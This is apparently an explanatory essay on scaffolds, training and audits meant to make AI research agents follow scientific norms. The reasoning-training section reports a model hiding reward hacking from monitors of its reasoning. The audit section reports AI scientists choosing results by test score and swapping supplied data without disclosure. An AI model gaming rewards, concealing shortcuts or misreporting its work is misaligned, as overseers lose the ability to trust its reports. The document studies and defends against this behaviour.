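Telling a research agent to follow good scientific practice may not be enough. GPT-6-Luna tried to limit its own search of the immigration data and still favoured significant results, and agents left evidence unused in 68 per cent of the traces that Ríos-García and colleagues labelled. Several groups have therefore tried to build scientific norms into an agent's scaffold or training. Five norms bear on simplicity:

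- *State the complexity measure before seeing the results.* An agent that can choose afterwards between counting symbols, constants or causes can call almost any hypothesis the simplest.
- *Keep rival hypotheses alive.* With only seven yeast readings, both the exponential and the logistic formula should stay on the list.
- *Seek tests that could refute the favoured hypothesis.* Another reading at hour 3 can't refute exponential growth, but one at hour 10 can.
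- *Report the whole Pareto front.* Readers can then see which longer equations the agent passed over and how much accuracy it gave up.
- *Check outside the original data.* Held-out data from the same laboratory often contain the same artifact.

These norms make it harder for an agent to settle a question by preference when it could have used measurements, without requiring the agent to prefer short or long hypotheses.

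### A register of beliefs

The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* introduced in July 2026, makes an agent keep a register of its hypotheses. The agent works as follows:

1. It registers a hypothesis with an observable prediction, a probability and a written reason for that probability.
2. It tests the hypothesis with its ordinary tools.
3. It attaches the result as evidence and states a new probability. For calculations and analyses, the software accepts the new probability only if the agent certifies that the method was adequate and the result valid.
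4. It can mark the hypothesis as supported once the probability is at least 0.8, or as refuted once it is at most 0.2. If it can't test a hypothesis any further, it shelves it and gives the reason.
5. It can refine a hypothesis or merge several, but only if they already have evidence attached or a verdict.

Nobody can delete an entry, and each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so later changes to the history would be visible.

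The register lets an outsider check each change in the agent's confidence. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In one run, the agent's probability for a hypothesis fell from 0.35 to 0.16, so the odds fell from 0.54 to 0.19. The agent had in effect treated the result as 2.8 times as probable if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. A reviewer can look up the result and judge whether it was that informative.

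In the trial's three materials science questions, the agent had to find out which crystal structure a machine-learned model of atomic forces favours for each compound in a family, and why. With GPT-5.5 as its language model, it proposed 10 to 20 hypotheses per question and settled all of them. The evidence sometimes overturned its expectations. Its confidence in one textbook explanation fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and its confidence in a refined version fell from 0.58 to 0.18.

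The researchers compared three runs of the agent with the register with three runs of the ordinary planning agent on one question, and counted no belief updates for the planning agent. Much of this difference comes from how they counted. Attaching evidence that changed a probability automatically counted as an update, and only the agent with the register had a tool for doing this. For the planning agent, a language model had to find updates in free text. The researchers didn't compare how often the two agents' explanations were correct.

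The agent may also have tested its favourite hypotheses too gently. Every hypothesis with a starting probability above 0.7 ended up supported, and the researchers acknowledge that weak tests could explain this. Entirely new hypotheses started at 0.35 on average, but merged ones started at 0.81, already above the threshold for support. A merged hypothesis that makes all its parents' claims can't be more probable than its least probable parent. The final rule for one family had four ranked clauses, and the agent gave it a probability of 0.97. If the clauses were independent, their probabilities would have to average above 0.99 to justify that. Merging can also correct the parents' mistakes, so the high figure isn't necessarily wrong. But the protocol doesn't ask for a hypothesis's complexity, so the agent gets no warning when it rescues a rule by adding exceptions.

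### Tracking conflicts and gaps

EpiCompass, from *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, keeps a similar record and also uses it to direct the search. After every experiment, it checks each hypothesis against all the results so far and labels each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The language model then divides a total probability of 1 among the hypotheses. The agent receives a summary that includes:

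- results that none of its hypotheses explains
- inputs that it has never varied, or has tried at only two values
- pairs of hypotheses that no experiment has separated

For the seven yeast readings, such a summary could show that no experiment so far distinguishes the exponential formula from the logistic one, which is a good reason to ask for a reading at hour 10.

To propose a new hypothesis, the agent generates four candidates, and the model selects the one that opens the most promising direction without contradicting the evidence. The prompt includes an instruction not to choose based on which law the model believes is true, which may reduce the influence of recall. When the agent first submits an answer, EpiCompass shows it the complete record and lets it revise the answer, submit it unchanged or run more experiments.

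The researchers compared EpiCompass with a plain agent and with an agent that had to try to refute its hypothesis before submitting it. All three had the same limits on experiments. On NewtonBench, the score is the percentage of altered physical laws for which the agent found the right form. On ActiveSciBench-Chem, which covers the rates of enzyme reactions, the score is the percentage of tasks in which the agent's law predicted almost the same values as the hidden law.

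| Benchmark | Language model | Plain agent | Refutation tests | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 53.7 | 60.9 |
| NewtonBench | Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.7 | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| NewtonBench | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5 | 66.5 | 72.1 |
| ActiveSciBench-Chem | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 64.2 | 75.3 | 79.0 |
| ActiveSciBench-Chem | Gemini-3.7-Flash | 87.7 | 70.4 | 90.1 |
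| ActiveSciBench-Chem | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 69.1 | 67.9 | 85.2 |

The evidence for EpiCompass is better than that for the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol because the EpiCompass trial measured correct answers. A scaffold can evidently matter more than it did in the traces Ríos-García and colleagues studied, although on NewtonBench the choice of model still made a larger difference than the scaffold.

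The researchers also counted traces in which an agent recognised conflicting evidence but kept its belief. These fell from 15.7 to 9.5 per cent of 243 traces, or from about 38 to 23. If the traces are independent, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 25. Removing the belief updates lowered Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's score by 3 points on NewtonBench and 11 on ActiveSciBench-Chem.

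Better predictions didn't always come with better explanations. On DiscoverPhysics, which simulates worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion, EpiCompass with Gemini-3.7-Flash had a tenth of the plain agent's prediction error. Its written explanations scored slightly lower (0.506 versus 0.539), though the comparison covers only 11 worlds.

EpiCompass also imposes a preference for simplicity. Its prompt for dividing the probability includes the instruction to "prefer simpler hypotheses when fit is comparable". The prompt mentions that extra free parameters make fitting easier, but doesn't define "simpler" or "comparable". The measurements in NewtonBench and ActiveSciBench-Chem were noiseless, so a formula that was too short would usually have shown clear errors. With noisy measurements, the same instruction could lead an agent to drop a real effect. The researchers didn't test the instruction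 separately, which would only have required deleting it and rerunning the benchmarks.

### Sequential tests with a known error rate

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system named after the philosopher Karl Popper that tests hypotheses stated in words. One such hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune-system protein. POPPER tests it by trying to refute the null hypothesis that the gene has no such effect.

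One agent designs a test. It sees the names and descriptions of the available data but not the values, so it can't choose a test because the result looks good. A language model then checks that the test is relevant, meaning that the null hypothesis really implies the "no difference" result that the test tries to refute. A second agent runs the test and reports a p-value, which POPPER converts into an e-value:

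e = κ · p^(κ − 1)

Here κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With κ = ½, as in the published example, the formula becomes e = 1 / (2√p). A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5.

If the null hypothesis is true, the e-value is at most 1 on average, like the payout on a fair one-dollar bet. POPPER multiplies the e-values of successive tests, and the product is also at most 1 on average. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can be 10 or more at most a tenth of the time. POPPER therefore accepts the hypothesis when the product reaches 10, which limits false positives to 10 per cent even though it decides after each test whether to continue. In the ZAP70 example, it ran four tests:

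| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the proteins interact physically? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Are the genes active in the same tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that affect ZAP70 also affect the pathway? | no result | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Are rare variants linked to immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The agent couldn't complete the third test, and the published total implies that POPPER counted it like a p-value of 1.

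Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of three real datasets, which destroys any relationship between the columns. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and set the permitted false-positive rate at 10 per cent.

| Method | False positives (%) | True hypotheses accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3, 8.2, 8.5 | 63.8, 58.0, 59.1 |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4, 34.0, 30.0 | 61.0, 89.7, 71.7 |
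| Fisher's older way of combining p-values | 31.1, 26.4, 17.3 | 74.1, 80.0, 65.0 |

The mathematical guarantee holds only if the agents run valid tests. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false positive rate reached 78 per cent on one dataset. Even with better models, misread p-values caused 36 per cent of the failures the researchers analysed. Nine computational biologists had error rates similar to POPPER's on one set of hypotheses but took almost ten times as long.

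POPPER in effect imposes a simplicity preference of known strength. "No relationship" is usually the simplest hypothesis, and POPPER rejects it only on evidence that would be rare if that hypothesis were true. This protects against noise but not against artifacts. The false-positive test couldn't include artifacts, because shuffling the columns removes them along with real relationships. In the yeast laboratory where technicians move stopped cultures to a second instrument, the instrument label really is associated with the outcome. POPPER could conclude from that laboratory's records that the instrument affects growth, and more tests on the same records would only increase the product.

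POPPER also doesn't choose between two relationships, such as exponential and logistic growth. In the EpiCompass trial, the agent with refutation tests used a version of POPPER that reported only whether each test passed. The tests helped two of the three models on NewtonBench but lowered Gemini-3.7-Flash's score on enzyme reactions from 87.7 to 70.4. Testing one hypothesis may have used up experiments that the agent needed to find a better one. EpiCompass used its own adaptation of POPPER, so the original might have done better.

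### Weighting many theories

Designers could also build a system that never commits to a single hypothesis. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed one, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero the same year to develop it. Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would answer questions using many theories, each weighted by its probability. Following Occam's razor, the system's prior would favour theories with short descriptions.

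Suppose that after seven yeast readings, a system gives the exponential law a probability of 0.8 and the logistic law 0.2. It would then predict an 80 per cent chance of about 1,080 at hour 10 and a 20 per cent chance of about 509. A brewer could use both numbers, and a scientist would see that hour 10 is a good time to measure because the two predictions are far apart.

Weighting the theories doesn't remove the simplicity preference, however. The rule based on alcohol and sugar, which describes the real cause, is 20 bits longer than the one based on the instrument label. If each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, the longer rule starts at a disadvantage of about a million to one. After 100 cultures from the first laboratory, the system would still favour the label by about 45 to 1, so its answers would be almost the same as if it had dropped the longer rule, even though it kept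 that rule on its list. The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it has no trial that could show how often this would happen.

### Judgement or only the record?

A protocol may change what an agent concludes or only what it writes down. In the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, one model proposes the hypotheses, judges the evidence and states the probabilities, so it could reach a conclusion and then choose probabilities to match. The designers suggest having a program or an independent agent check the evidence. EpiCompass already compares predictions with results by calculation, and its higher scores are good evidence that it changed some conclusions. The trial of the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol provides no such evidence.

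An experiment could separate the two effects by giving the same tasks to three versions of an agent. One would use the full protocol, another would keep free-form notes of the same length, and the third would fill in the register but never see it again. If the write-only register helped as much as the full protocol, the benefit would come from writing things down, not from consulting them. Researchers could also reverse a result in the register before the agent reads it. If the agent's conclusion stays the same, it is probably not using the register.

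The model also has to be good enough to keep the record. In one run with the older GPT-4.1, the agent registered three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

A record can be useful even if it doesn't change the conclusion. For example, a register would have shown readers the drag law that Chauhan's agent fitted and then rejected, and why the agent rejected it.

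### Training on the reasoning

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that reasoning itself has to become a target of training. The most direct method is to reward or penalise what a model writes while it reasons, but this can backfire. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage on this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It describes a small training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The figures concern reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. During the run:

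- signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent
- words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent
- the share of hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline.

The pressure therefore reduced disclosure, but hacking apparently became more common. If signs of hacking in the solutions are proportional to the number of hacks, undisclosed hacks became about four times as common, while disclosed hacks fell by only a tenth. Someone who counted words about hacking would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half.

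The same could happen with scientific norms. If a developer rewarded sentences such as "I considered a rival hypothesis", an agent might write them more often without considering more rival hypotheses. The analogy is imperfect because Google measured how often a model mentioned its shortcuts, not how well it weighed hypotheses.

It would be safer to reward what an agent does. On tasks with planted laws, a program can check whether the agent took a measurement on which rival laws disagree. It can also reward honest probabilities by paying the agent ln q, where q is the probability that the agent gave to the law that turned out to be true. Suppose an agent's evidence supports a 70 per cent chance of exponential growth and a 30 per cent chance of logistic growth. If it reports q for exponential growth, its expected reward is

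0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The expected score is highest at q = 0.7, where it equals −0.61. Reporting 0.99 lowers it to −1.39, so the score penalizes overconfidence. But the agent would also learn how often short laws are true in the training tasks, as the transformers of Deora and colleagues did, and might favor short laws just as strongly where they are less often true.

### What reviewers can find in logs and code

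An audit can examine work an agent has already done. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source AI scientists, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults in machine-learning research: choosing favourable datasets, letting test data leak into training, reporting only flattering measures, and using test scores to decide which result to report. The systems had to find a hidden rule that sorts strings of coloured shapes, a task the researchers invented so that the systems couldn't know it from their training text.

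To check for selection by test score, the researchers gave each system five versions of a project, ranked by their training and validation results. They then reversed the test scores so that the worst-ranked version had the best score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that version before the reversal, but picked it 49 per cent of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

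In another experiment, they gave 20 or 30 per cent of the test examples the wrong label, so no legitimate method should have scored much above 80 or 70 per cent, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97 to 100 per cent in four of 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied data or used only part of it, and didn't always disclose this in its papers. Mislabelling a known share of the test examples can therefore reveal a fault even to someone who sees only the final score.

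Luo and colleagues then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as an auditor. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

| Fault | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable datasets | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Leaked test data | 45.5 | 80.0 |
| Flattering measures | 49.0 | 73.5 |
| Selection by test score | 53.5 | 70.0 |
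| Overall | 51.4 | 74.0 |

Given only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. With the logs and code, it caught 78 per cent of the faulty projects but also flagged 30 per cent of the sound ones. That false-positive rate is a serious problem where faults are rare. If 10 per cent of submitted papers had a fault, only about 22 per cent of the flagged papers would be faulty.

Newer models would probably do better, but the researchers planted some of the faults by hand, and natural ones may be harder to find. The researchers recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for research by AI scientists. The results support that recommendation, but they do not justify letting an auditor of this quality reject papers without a human check.

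None of the four faults concerns simplicity. An agent can use the right data, report everything honestly and still choose a law mainly because it is short.

### A two-by-two audit

Auditors could test for this by planting laws and independently varying whether the true law is simple or complex and whether the data contain an artifact simpler than the law.

For the yeast cultures, the simple law could be that growth stops when alcohol passes a cut-off, and the complex law that it also stops when sugar runs low. To create the artifact, technicians would move stopped cultures to a second instrument. When no artifact is wanted, they would assign instruments at random. The auditors would also make sure that some shorter rule always fits the complex law's data fairly well, but measurably worse than the true law does.

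Consider an imaginary agent that always submits the shortest rule with a good fit. Its success rates would be:

| | No simpler artifact | Simpler artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Simple law | 100% | 0% |
| Complex law | 0% | 0% |

On an ordinary test without artifacts, in which 90 per cent of the laws are simple, this agent would score 90 per cent even though it would get none of the complex laws right. On an audit with equal numbers of tasks in all four conditions, it would score 25 per cent.

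A low score on complex laws could also mean that the agent can't find long laws. Auditors could check this by repeating those tasks with the true law on a list of candidates. An agent that picks the true law from the list but never proposes it unprompted has trouble searching. If it still picks a shorter law that fits measurably worse, its preference for simplicity is too strong. Before either test, the auditors should ask the model for the law without any data, as in earlier tests of recall.

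Some failures aren't the agent's fault. Suppose the simple law takes 15 bits to state, compared with 25 for the complex law and 5 for the instrument label. With 100 cultures and the error rates used earlier, the total description lengths in bits are:

| Rule | Simple law is true | Complex law is true |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument label alone | 34 | 34 |
| True law alone | 29 | 39 |
| True law combined with the label | 27 | 37 |

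A program that minimised description length would report only the label when the law is complex, and would add the label to the correct rule even when the law is simple. Auditors should therefore let the agent request cultures from a second laboratory that assigns instruments at random, and record whether it does so. An agent that never requests them has not followed the norm of checking outside the original data, whatever rule it reports.

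The audit also needs enough tasks. With 50 tasks in each condition, a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences between agents could easily be due to chance.

### Expressing the same data in other variables

A formula's length depends on the choice of variables, so auditors could check whether an agent's conclusion also depends on that choice. They would first run the agent several times on the original data to see how often its answer varies by chance. They would then replace a variable with an equivalent one, run the agent again, translate the resulting laws back into the original variables and compare them with the laws from the first runs.

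A change of units should never alter the conclusion. SINDy with a fixed threshold failed this test in the earlier yeast example.

Replacing the amount of yeast y with r = y/(665 − y) is a harder test, because it makes the logistic law shorter than the exponential. If the measurements clearly favour one law, the agent should still report that law after the change of variable. If its answer changes, the data probably hadn't settled the question, and the agent should have reported both laws.

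The auditors also have to convert the measurement errors. A reading of 660 gives r = 132 and a reading of 662 gives r = 221, so a difference of two units in the amount of yeast becomes a difference of almost 90 in r. An agent that treated all values of r as equally reliable might change its answer for that reason alone.

Auditors of language-model agents should also vary the wording and order of the prompt. Luo and colleagues gave Agent Laboratory two equally suitable measures of accuracy, one weighted by shape and one by colour. The system used only the shape measure in all 20 runs when the prompt listed that measure first, but used both in 17 of 20 runs when the colour measure came first. In a separate test, it had to choose four datasets from a list of 20, and it took the first four in 82 per cent of its selections.

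An agent that reports exponential growth for every culture would always pass this check, so passing doesn't show that an agent is right. Auditors also need to change the planted law and confirm that the agent's answer changes with it.

### Who could run the audits

Developers have the logs, the code and the computing budget to run all these checks before they release an agent. But they could train the agent on the audit's laws, which would inflate its score. Independent researchers could avoid this by planting new laws each time, and they would need only ordinary access to the agent to run the two-by-two audit and the check on variables. Journals can demand the logs and code behind a paper, but they would need access to the agent and a budget to rerun it on altered data.

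Some faults would escape all of them. A complete log of one run doesn't cover other runs. If a team ran its agent ten times and submitted only the most striking result, the log for that result would be accurate. But if each run independently has a 5 per cent chance of a false finding, ten runs have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one. The linked entries of the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol protect only the history of a single run, so they wouldn't prevent this. A journal could require teams to register every run before it starts, though it would have to trust them to comply.

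Planted tasks also contain only the laws and artifacts that the auditors thought of, and an agent may recognise such a task and work more carefully than usual. An agent's scores in the four conditions don't show whether its answer for an unexplained dataset is right, because nobody knows which condition applies to that dataset.
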